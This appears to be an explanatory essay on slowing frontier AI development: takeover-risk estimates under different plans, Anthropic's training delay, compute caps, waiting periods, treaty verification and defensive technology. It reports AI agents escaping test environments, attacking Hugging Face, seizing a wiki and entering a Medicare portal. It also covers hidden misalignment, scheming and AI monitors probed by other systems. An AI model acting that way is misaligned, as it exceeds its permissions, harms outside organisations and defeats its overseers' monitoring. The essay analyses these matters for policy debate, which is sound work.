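| Plan | Who is willing to act | What safety work has to draw on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Major governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years, with heavy investment in safety |
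| B | The US government | A lead of 1 to 3 years, which the government secures |
| C | The leading AI company | Its own lead of 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that is mostly not interested | A limited share of the company's computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. That gap of 68 percentage points reflects differences in effort and competence as well as ten years of delay. A world that could carry out Plan A would also spend far more on safety, and its leaders would take the danger more seriously.

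An invented example shows how much this matters. Here the percentages are the risk of a takeover.

| | Little safety work | A large and competent safety effort |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 70% | 50% |
| Ten-year delay | 60% | 10% |

The delay removes 10 points of risk if people neglect safety and 40 points if they work hard on it. The 60-point difference between the top left and bottom right reflects both the delay and the extra safety work, so the delay can't be credited with all of it. If the real situation is anything like this, time and safety research are closer to complements than substitutes.

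The AI Futures Project has seen something similar in its tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. In one game, the governments sharply cut the computing power available for AI development. Few researchers could work with the AI systems, and the systems couldn't do much alignment research themselves, so little had improved after several years. A new US administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. Kokotajlo recalls that something like this happened about twice in roughly ten games that began with the US and China interested in a deal. Those games still went much better on average than the others. The results depend heavily on the players, one of whom decides whether the AI systems are aligned, so the games are more useful for finding weaknesses in a plan than for measuring its value.

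Greenblatt recommends putting most effort into making Plans C and D work better, which gives AI companies' staff and leaders a central role. Waiting for governments to choose Plan A could leave nothing in place if they don't. But the roadmap for a company in the Plan C situation describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome, even if the company follows the roadmap's advice.

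### From 75% to about 40%

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, illustrates how much one government might reduce the risk of an irreversible AI takeover. It supposes that AI developing at full speed would take a year and a half to go from fully automating coding to outperforming top human experts at almost every mental task, and that the risk of takeover at that pace would be 75%. A strict US regime could reduce the risk to about 40% while the US stayed ahead of China. The forecasters say they are highly uncertain about these numbers.

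Under the regime, outside experts with the same access as employees would estimate the risk that each company's work creates, and the government would set a limit. With three leading companies, the limit would average roughly 1% a month for each, which is far higher than other industries accept. For example, US regulators allow an aircraft at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% monthly risk, spread over the hours in a month, is nearly 14,000 times as high.

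Even with a limit on monthly risk, slowing down can increase the total risk because the danger lasts for more months. If the risks are independent, three companies that each run a 1% risk each month for 18 months create a total risk of about 42%. Over three years at the same monthly risk, the total would be about 66%. Taking twice as long reduces the total risk only if it cuts the monthly risk by more than half.

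There are good reasons to think it could, since a risk limit rewards a company for choosing models whose reasoning people can read, paying for better monitoring and giving somebody the authority to withdraw a dangerous model. But this also means that the 35 points come from a whole system of regulation, not just from delay, and that system needs competent assessors who can resist pressure from the companies. The AI Futures Project warns that a badly run version could displace simpler rules that are harder to cheat, and that a hostile government could use risk assessments to punish companies it disliked. A limit on near-term risk may also do little to encourage research that takes years to produce results.

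### A decade under "AI 2040: Plan A"

International cooperation could provide much more time. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) describes a detailed scenario, intended as a recommendation rather than a prediction, in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim is to spread development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

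*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the design. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down the existing ones. The forecasters estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of the existing chips. The chips go to licensed data centres, where each side can check what the other is doing. Companies keep training and selling AI, but its capabilities must stay under a limit that the two countries raise together. The companies must also publish their research so that outsiders can spot unsafe methods.

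In the mid-2030s, the ceiling stops rising at about the level of the best human experts. Kokotajlo describes how alignment could then improve in stages:

1. AI systems from different companies monitor everything that an AI system does, while other systems try to get past the monitors and expose their weaknesses.
2. Researchers find out how the systems are misaligned, then change the training and the designs until the systems seem honest and their reasoning is well understood. This doesn't prove that they will stay honest in every new situation.
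3. Vast numbers of these systems work on methods that are more reliable, and perhaps on new kinds of AI whose behaviour people can prove things about.
4. Governments allow superintelligence only if this work succeeds. If it doesn't, the pause continues.

Even if governments adopt Plan A, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. The project's estimate is a 5–20% chance that the plan, or something like it, happens. If the risk is 75% without the plan and 15% with it, a 5–20% chance of adoption lowers the overall risk by 3 to 12 percentage points. Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable under a well-run Plan A, but he doesn't expect people to solve it in time.

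The estimates of 7%, 15%, 40% and 75% are forecasters' judgements, because nobody has data on how often superintelligence leads to catastrophe. They aren't four independent opinions, since Greenblatt also worked on the AI 2040 material. They also don't all describe the same event, since "total catastrophe" can include disasters other than an AI takeover. Still, they show that some of the people who have thought most about delay expect it to reduce the risk greatly, but to leave more risk than any other industry would accept.

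### Faults that stay hidden

More time helps researchers fix the faults they can find. But a misaligned system that understands its situation might behave well until it no longer needs to, so several more years of good behaviour would be little evidence that it was aligned. Kokotajlo regards hidden faults as a central reason alignment can't be done in a few months, but they are also a reason to doubt that a decade would be enough.

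Repeating a test has the same limit as adding safety layers that share a weakness. If a fifth of hidden faults can escape every test of a certain kind, repeating those tests will never catch more than 80% of the faults. Extra time then helps only if researchers use it to invent a different kind of test, such as one that reads a model's internal workings, or to redesign the model so that it has fewer places where a fault could go unnoticed.

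Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction, predicts that people working with AI systems on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. The blogger thezvi quotes this prediction in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. As Kokotajlo understands MIRI's view, officials would approve a design that only seemed aligned, so the second stage would never have trustworthy AI systems to do its research.

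Plan A doesn't require anyone to move on by a certain date. Its first stage is designed for systems that may be misaligned, and relies on keeping them in secure data centres. Soares himself thinks that attempting Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop altogether. But being allowed to wait longer doesn't help if leaders wrongly believe they have finished, and Soares expects them to make that mistake.

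### Computing power builds up during a pause

Pausing one part of AI development can make another part more dangerous. Under Plan A, companies hold back software improvements but keep building data centres. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, compares the unused computing power to dry wood piling up near a fire. If the deal collapsed, developers could use all of it to make AI improve itself.

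Davidson calculates how much faster AI could improve itself if the deal collapsed. In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes AI's self-improvement about five times as fast. Self-improvement would therefore be 25 times as fast (5 × 5) after a collapse in 2033, and about 600 times as fast after a collapse in 2040. A process that would have taken a year before the deal would take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second.

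The last figure is probably too extreme. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that research needs more than computing power. If an experiment takes a week, the next one has to wait a week, however many computers are available. But even if a year shrank only to two months, people would have much less time to notice a problem and respond.

Plan A proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's new computing power. The US would put its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working without regular permission from the other side. Davidson doubts that this would work. Inspectors might take several days to detect cheating, and by then the cheater's AI could have finished improving itself. A government that caught its rival cheating might also join the race instead of retaliating, because retaliation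 would lead to the destruction of its own data centres too, and possibly much of both economies.

Davidson tentatively prefers to limit hardware first and let software improve slowly. If that turned out to be a mistake, governments could allow more data centres later, whereas it would be very hard to persuade anyone to demolish existing ones. The drawback is that developers would have less computing power to run safer designs. With ten times as many chips, a developer can run a readable model that is a tenth as efficient. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer and remains sympathetic to Plan A overall.

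This objection matters more if the risk from AI without a deal is low. Suppose someone puts the risk at 75% with no deal, 15% with a deal that lasts and 95% after a deal that collapses. By those estimates, a deal lowers the risk if the chance of collapse is below 75%. Someone who puts the same three risks at 20%, 5% and 80% should oppose the deal if the chance of collapse is above 20%. A short pause in one country has less of this problem because less computing power builds up.

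### What people lose by waiting

AI could help cure diseases and protect against other disasters, so delaying it does harm even if the delay makes AI safer. Alexander mentions nuclear war and engineered pandemics among the dangers that AI might reduce, and thinks holding back technology has historically been a terrible bet. If advanced AI would remove a 0.2% annual risk of some other catastrophe, postponing it by ten years would add about two percentage points to the risk of that catastrophe. That is small compared with the reductions in risk that Greenblatt and Kokotajlo hope for, but large for someone who puts the risk from misalignment at only 3%. The added risk also grows with each year of delay, while each extra year of safety research probably helps less than the one before. Alexander concludes that a delay should last for decades at most.

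Kokotajlo's main reply is that Plan A would still feel very fast. It allows AI as good as the best human experts, and its scenario has the economy growing by 85% in one year in the early 2030s. On this view, people would wait only a few extra years for a cure for cancer. He adds that even AI frozen at its current level would transform society over 20 years about as much as the internet did. But his main reply relies on the plan's economic forecasts, which thezvi considers one of its weaker points. If growth is much slower, people would lose less by waiting, but they would also have less reason to put up with the restrictions.

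How much a slowdown hurts defence depends on what defenders lack. In computer security, most already have capable enough AI. Open-source maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported to them, so a pause in new models would have given them a chance to catch up. But a pause would hurt a country that needed more capable AI to design a vaccine.

### Learning by building

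Another objection is that researchers learn to make AI safe by building it. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok questions whether a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone anything about making Claude Mythos safe. He argues that alignment has improved alongside capabilities and will keep improving because customers want products they can control.

This is a good argument against stopping early and waiting for a theory, but a weaker one against pausing later. In 2023, there was no model like Mythos for researchers to examine. Larsen replied that Plan A recommends developing AI quickly until it matches top human experts, and only then pausing. He and Tabarrok seem to agree that researchers learn more from more capable systems. They disagree about whether, at some level of capability, the next system would be too dangerous to learn from.

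Tabarrok's point about customers applies best to faults that customers notice. A company loses business if its coding assistant deletes files, but not, for now, if the assistant has a hidden goal that makes no difference until it is much more capable. Such a system might also harm many people who never bought it, so the market gives the company too little reason to look for the fault.

### Too little delay or too much?

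Some critics of Plan A want a much longer or stricter pause. Soares favours what the scenario calls Plan S, a complete shutdown of AI development. One commenter in the forum discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement wants to restrict what AI researchers may publish, because somebody might discover a method efficient enough to work without a large data centre. Plan A, by contrast, makes companies publish their research.

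Another commenter proposes dismantling the factories that make advanced chips and the machines that equip them. Rebuilding the industry might take 10 to 20 years, so the race would not resume immediately if an agreement broke down. Governments are better at controlling physical objects such as chips and factories than software, and the commenter doubts that regulators could slow software progress by more than half. In one hypothetical example, an Indian company publishes a vague account of a new training method, and its national regulator approves it. By the time American officials have asked questions, other companies have copied the method. A month later, tests suggest that it makes models more likely to scheme, but the president is busy with a war and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over a test result.

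The AI Futures Project accepts that these alternatives might be as good as Plan A or better. It worries mainly that a shutdown would eventually break down after achieving little. A secret project would also be more dangerous if everyone else had stopped, because it would face no competition from more capable AI. Kokotajlo says he might support a shutdown instead if it proved easier to agree on and more stable.

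Other critics think Plan A goes much too far. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds it implausible that superintelligence would have the nearly unlimited power the scenario gives it. The technology writer Ramez Naam calls the controls on computing and research a recipe for authoritarianism, and thinks they violate at least the spirit of the US constitution's protections for free speech and against unreasonable searches. Kokotajlo replies that a fast race is more likely to produce a dictator, because whoever wins it could command an army of AI systems that nobody else could match. Publishing how companies train their models would also make it harder for a president or chief executive to give them secret loyalties. This reply is reasonable if superintelligence is close, but if it isn't, the restrictions would give governments new powers with very little benefit.

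Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, doesn't know which of these worlds we are in. He suggests that the two sides agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25% or an exceptionally severe pandemic, and become more open to a slowdown if enough of them appear. People who expect no such trouble could accept this because they don't think they will ever have to act on it. thezvi likes the idea but doubts anyone would keep the promise, since AI developers have already passed several points that people once called red lines. The proposal also does little about hidden misalignment, which might give no warning until it was too late to pause.

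## How much time can companies and governments buy?

A developer can delay a new AI model before training it, before using it internally, or before releasing it to the public. These delays protect against different dangers but are easy to confuse. When Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had delayed the start of a training run, Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described the decision as a pause on the model's release.

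### Why limits on release are not enough

Delaying release works best against misuse, because people outside the company can't use a model for attacks without access to it. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, which detect harmful requests.

This does little to reduce danger inside the company. A finished but unreleased model can already write code, run experiments and help to train its successor. If it is misaligned, it could sabotage that work or break out of its test environment. Thieves could also steal its weights. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists other incidents from the same months in which OpenAI's agents left their test environments. Some took over a German software wiki and used it as a message board, and others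 got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents.

Delaying only the release of an AI could even increase the danger inside the company. The company can shift computing power from serving customers to research, and outsiders find out later what its AI can do.

Delaying internal use deals with this more directly. Johnson quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company limited its own use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The weights still exist during such a delay, so someone could steal them. Delaying training removes that danger too, but only until training starts.

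### Anthropic's six weeks

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and that developers need to slow down enough to make good choices. The earlier *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September, called for slower gains in capability so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

The second essay announced several steps that Anthropic had taken on its own. The company postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will wait longer if its safety work hasn't progressed enough by January. The company is also moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards,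 in addition to dozens who moved earlier, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Parekh (2026), who writes an AI newsletter, notes that safety and security work is exempt.

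Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project ran the delay through its model of AI progress and got a much smaller number. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's estimates for this delay and for the waiting periods. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives a rougher estimate for a cap on the computing power companies use to make AI more capable.

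| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| A 14-day waiting period throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| A 60–90 day waiting period throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
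| A 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | The period of very rapid self-improvement | About a year |

The figures for waiting periods and the training delay are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland thinks 2–3 days is slightly too low. The estimates for the 60–90 day period are based on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

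### How six weeks turns into a few days

Delaying a training run adds almost nothing to the total delay because the rest of the research continues. People and older models keep improving algorithms and data, so a run that begins in January uses better methods than one begun in November and produces a more capable model. The main loss is that researchers work for six weeks without the new model's help.

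Suppose the new model would make research 10% faster. In 42 days without it, the company falls behind by 4.2 days of work at the old speed, which it makes up in about 3.8 days once it has the model. The numbers are invented, and the AI Futures Project's model is more complicated, but it gives a delay of the same order of magnitude.

Waiting sets a company back further as AI contributes more to its research. If a new model doubled the speed of research, each 14-day wait would set the company back seven days, and waiting for four such models would set it back four weeks. A short wait for every model can therefore matter more than a longer wait that happens once.

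In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) calls the methods that accumulate during a training delay a "software overhang". These methods can produce a sudden jump when training resumes, and a thief could steal them before then. They build up much as unused chips do under Plan A.

The 2–3 days are only the delay in the arrival of dangerous capabilities. If Anthropic's security staff need six weeks to protect the next model's weights, they still get all six weeks before there are any weights to steal. This kind of delay is most useful when a company has a specific job to finish before training, but it does very little to give the world more time.

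Faster AI progress also leaves the world less time. According to Ortutay, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help. At double speed, a year's progress takes six months, and a six-week delay recovers only about a quarter of the six months lost.

### Halts and fixed shares of computing power

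The AI Futures Project has described several ways for a government to slow developers down. The simplest is a temporary halt, in which developers may use their computing power only to run existing models for customers and must leave any spare capacity idle. Auditing this would be fairly easy because any training would be a violation, so the group thinks the US government could impose a halt with almost no preparation. Companies could partly get around it by generating training data in advance, and their staff would keep finding more efficient ways to run models. The group sees a halt as a stopgap while officials prepare rules under which training can resume.

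Requiring companies to reserve minimum shares of their computing power for customers and safety research would let work on more capable models continue slowly. In the group's example, a company has to use at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. The company keeps earning money, and safety researchers get far more computing power than they have now.

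Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, because many projects contribute to both. The proposed solution is to make companies publish the code and results from the safety share. A company that secretly used it to improve its models would then be paying for improvements that every competitor could use. But a company might keep its newest methods out of experiments that it had to publish, making the safety research less relevant to its newest models. The group suggests starting with a safety share of about 5%, letting auditors approve exceptions to publication, and raising the share once the arrangement works.

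Larsen and Dean, two forecasters, propose limiting capabilities research directly. Each company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, which model it used and how long it took. AI systems and people would then sort the jobs by whether they helped make AI more capable. An independent auditor would check the results, and the company would publish the totals. Larsen and Dean don't expect the resulting year of delay to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to set up something more lasting.

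A company can cheat either by mislabeling jobs that the auditor sees or by running forbidden jobs on chips that the auditor doesn't know about. In the supplements to the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that the basic version couldn't withstand determined cheating, but argue that further measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company with a 15% cap could use 21%, two fifths more than the rule allows.

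### Waiting periods and risk limits

Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. The AI Futures Project has suggested nine months.

This design has an unusual political advantage because people who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development have less reason to object to it. Waiting nine months would set a company back only a little if models improve slowly, but a great deal if they improve very fast. The design also encourages companies to release models to the public before using them for AI research, so governments and other outsiders would see new capabilities before those capabilities helped to produce the next ones.

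Checking compliance with this rule is hard because auditors need to know which models the company is running and decide whether each task counts as AI research. Exemptions for testing and safety work are useful, but companies could mislabel other research to qualify for them. Lifland points out in the paper on disclosures that a company could also have its publicly released model do the research and then bring the results back inside, or buy the same help from a competitor. Auditors therefore have to account for all the company's computing power, even though the rule doesn't limit it.

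*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), by two members of the group, rates caps on computing power as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Caps slow research immediately, while waiting periods have more effect later. Leaving politics aside, the two writers would use both measures.

The limit on monthly risk described earlier is the most flexible design and depends most on judgement. The government would average the outside assessors' estimates to get one figure for each company, keeping each assessor's weight the same across companies. The assessors can't wait for a failure to test their estimates, because the failure would be irreversible.

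Amodei favours a related approach, in which an agency blocks the training or use of models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety. He said he was also open to limits on computing power, but Johnson reports that he is more enthusiastic about these conditional pauses because they reward companies for building safer technology. In August the AI Futures Project also thought a well-run limit on risk would be ideal, but by December it preferred caps on computing power, at least for now.

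This disagreement is partly about how good risk assessment is. If assessors could reliably tell which models were dangerous, a conditional rule would be better, because it would delay only those models. Lifland thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable given the current science. A cap slows everyone by a known amount even if the assessors are wrong, but it also delays some research that was never dangerous.

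### How long before China catches up?

A company that slows down alone can lose its lead to another American company within a few months. A national rule removes that problem because it applies to all American companies at once. The limit is then how long Chinese companies need to catch up.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China in AI capabilities by about four to eight months. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if US companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from American work. Chinese companies use algorithms that Americans discovered and train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), so they would progress more slowly with no new American models to copy. Amodei similarly writes that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

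The group concludes that a US slowdown could buy "at most a year or so" unless China also slowed down. That is enough for a 60–90 day waiting period, which uses up 3.5 to 5 months. It is also roughly the delay that the 15% cap would cause, but far less than the decade in Plan A.

Parrack, who works at Forethought, argues that counting months of lead understates how much the US could slow down. The US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to computing power, so he estimates that the American company would do research only about 1.9 times as fast if their AI systems were equally good. On that estimate, it could work at just over half speed without losing any of its lead. A year's research would then take about 23 months, leaving 11 months for safety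 work.

Parrack adds that an unrestrained race wastes time. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If a steadier pace avoided some of these setbacks, it might cause little delay overall.

He considers several ways his argument could fail. China might pool its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs separate. America's overall lead in computing power gives some protection against this, since a company with a fifth of the American total would still have 1.8 times as much as all of China. A failure of export controls, the rules that limit China's access to advanced chips, would be more serious because it would shrink that lead. Theft would do similar damage faster, because a country that steals a finished model doesn't need the computing power used to train it.

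The size of the lead therefore depends partly on security. If another government can steal each new American model soon after training, going faster doesn't put the US further ahead. The AI Futures Project thinks slowing research while quickly improving security could even leave the US with a larger lead once AI surpasses people.

### What a treaty would have to verify

Competition from China limits how much time companies and governments can buy, and a treaty with China would remove that limit. The AI Futures Project estimates that an international agreement could buy years and potentially decades. The agreement could use the same designs, from caps to risk limits, and officials would have time to test them and correct their mistakes.

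The inspections have to be much stronger, however. An American auditor who suspects a company can call on whistleblowers, courts and the police, but a government that wants to cheat controls its own courts and police. It can get into the data centre, tamper with equipment or interfere with the supply of chips. Inspectors would therefore rely less on company records and more on hardware, such as devices on the network cables that reveal whether the chips are training a model. Another option is to modify chips so they can run existing models but not train new ones.

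Inspectors would also have to look for chips outside the declared data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave at most 1.5% for a secret project. But under a long agreement, even a small project would have years to work, and nobody would be checking its safety.

None of these tools is ready for use between governments. The group thinks that if the two countries signed an agreement tomorrow, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips, because neither could prove what the chips were doing. That would be very expensive, so whether leaders are willing to sign later could depend on preparation now. The group recommends developing the hardware early and preventing a build-up of unmonitored chips.

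The AI Futures Project gives Plan A, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance. A treaty would buy much more time than a domestic slowdown but is much less likely to happen. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a treaty has a 10% chance of buying ten years and a domestic rule has a 50% chance of buying one. On average, the treaty would buy one year and the domestic rule half a year. Comparing averages can be misleading, though, because a government has to plan for the likely case in which there is no treaty. The two measures also support each other, since auditors who had practised on American companies would know what to ask for in an international agreement.

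### Slow down, stop or carry on?

Amodei rejects a full stop for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He thinks people can make the risks very small with the right choices, and he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build AI safely.

The AI Futures Project disagrees about how long this would take. Lifland writes that keeping the risk very small requires slowing down for many years, which the US lead doesn't allow, and that Amodei says little about international coordination. The group would have the US pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a treaty. If China were determined to race anyway, the US would resume research, but as slowly as it could without losing the race.

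Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks Anthropic should stop even if its competitors don't. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if Anthropic needs six more generations of models to reach the point of no return, waiting 14 days for each postpones that point by 84 days. Even that delay assumes that no research happens during the waits. He argues that anyone on course to destroy the world has an unconditional duty to delay or avoid doing so, without waiting for guarantees from competitors.

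RogerDearnaley gives the main argument against Anthropic stopping, in a comment on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Suppose things go well 80% of the time if Anthropic develops advanced AI quickly, and 60% of the time if a less careful company does. If Anthropic stopped and the less careful company developed it instead, the chance of a good outcome would fall by 20 percentage points.

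This leaves out the possibility that stopping would persuade others to slow down, which is half the purpose of the strategy Häggström supports, "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". If a general slowdown had a 90% chance of going well and Anthropic had an 80% chance of success, stopping would be the better choice only if it had more than a two-thirds chance of causing a slowdown. If Anthropic's chance were 65%, that threshold would fall to one in six. So the dispute depends heavily on how much safer Anthropic is than its competitors, which the company is badly placed to judge impartially.

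Zvi Mowshowitz also doubts that Anthropic's example is enough. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices attract staff and customers and push other companies to copy them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic can lead by example only by racing towards superintelligence, which makes others race too.

Some people reject the whole idea. Parekh reports that several technology leaders quickly backed Amodei's September essay, but that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed and Washington called it a hoax. According to a headline in Kahn (2026), the investor David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the US state offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. The comparison raises a fair concern about bureaucracy, but it is a weaker argument against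 requiring approval at all, since states do require driving tests. Opponents who think the danger is small have a stronger argument, which is that people lose benefits by waiting.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Anton Leicht (2026) takes a position between these camps. He thinks it would be a blunder to halt AI and then restart from a worse position, but that governments will probably try to control the speed of AI before long. He complains that nobody has settled what this would mean in practice, so opponents can attack proposals no one has made and supporters can promise benefits no mechanism would deliver.

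### What companies have done without a law

Calls for a voluntary slowdown have a poor record. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking for a six-month pause on powerful new models. Gizmodo notes that no policy followed, and that Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company a few months later.

Companies stopped some work in 2026 after their systems had caused trouble. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training environments while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened its test environments. A well-known commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) welcomed the pauses but asked the companies to act before an accident next time. Anthropic's six-week delay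 fits that request. It didn't frighten investors either. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though other news may have contributed.

Outsiders can't easily check a voluntary delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on later training stages, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. Published and audited figures for computing power would be better evidence than either commenter's guess.

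### What current laws and agreements can do

American states have passed the main binding rules. *New York RAISE Act*, by The Paypers (November 2026), summarises two of them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. An Illinois law adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

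Under these requirements, the public and the authorities learn what developers are doing, but none of them sets a waiting period, caps computing power for research or makes a company get permission before training. The penalties are also too small to change the pace of development. The maximum penalty for a first violation of the New York law is $1 million. According to Kahn, Anthropic was on course in August for $65 billion in annual revenue, and a company with that revenue earns $1 million in about eight minutes.

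The federal government relies on voluntary commitments, set out in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Having to meet such standards before training a model could delay a company somewhat, but a company that broke a voluntary commitment would mainly risk embarrassment and political pressure.

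Embedded evaluators have the best view of what happens before release. Anthropic has given six METR staff much the same access as employees. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company can ask for narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with four organisations that let the company redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. The evaluators at either company can warn people about a dangerous model, but they can't stop the company from training or using it.

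Information can slow a developer indirectly. An unfavorable report might worry a company's customers, persuade legislators to act or lead the company to hold a model back. Evaluators who already know a company's systems could also start checking compliance with a waiting period or a cap much sooner than a new agency could. But at present the company decides how to respond to a finding, as Anthropic did after the public learned that METR had found the company's progress had doubled in speed.

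Amodei wants Congress to change this. His outline would require companies to assess risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and to accept embedded evaluators and outside testing. The government could block training and internal use as well as release, through a defined process that limits arbitrary decisions. Johnson reports that Amodei suggests giving a federal standards centre the power to decide when a pause is warranted. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed the regulations. Mowshowitz agrees on both points.

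Congress might pass such a law. Democrats won the House in November 2026, after a campaign in which many voters turned against AI. Their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had said in September that regulating AI would be a top priority. Until a law passes, the length of any delay in the US depends on what the companies choose to do and what the government can persuade them to accept.

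## How much protection can defensive technology add?

Slower AI development only helps against misuse if people use the extra time to prepare. Vitalik Buterin, who suggested agreeing in advance on warning signs for a slowdown, also has a plan for what to build. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), published a month after Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technological progress, he shares Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but wants people to choose which kinds to speed up. His approach, defensive acceleration (d/acc), favours technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack.

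### Buterin's plan and its fallbacks

The essay covers four kinds of defence, and Buterin's follow-up, *d/acc* (2025), gives examples of them:

- Physical defence includes solar panels and batteries, which can keep a town running if the grid fails.
- Biological defence includes cleaner indoor air and vaccines with openly published designs.
- Cyber defence includes sandboxing, which confines a program so that it can't damage the rest of the computer.
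- Information defence includes Community Notes, through which users of a social network add context to misleading posts.

The "d" also stands for "decentralised" and "democratic". Buterin wants tools that protect people whoever is in charge, because authorities can cause disasters themselves. He gives Covid as an example, writing that government-funded research may have started the pandemic (this remains disputed) and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus was airborne.

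This preference suits some defences better than others. Anyone can buy an air filter, but checking orders for synthetic DNA works well only if the rules cover every supplier, and a national stockpile needs somebody to run it.

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there isn't time to build all these defences, so governments also have to slow down the dangerous technology. The 2025 essay therefore adds two fallback measures.

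The first is legal liability. If an AI system causes harm, victims could sue its users, its developers, or the companies that offer it as a service. Buterin also suggests holding people liable if an AI system takes over their equipment and uses it in a catastrophic attack, which would give every owner a reason to improve security. But this would be hard on a village water company, which couldn't pay for the damage.

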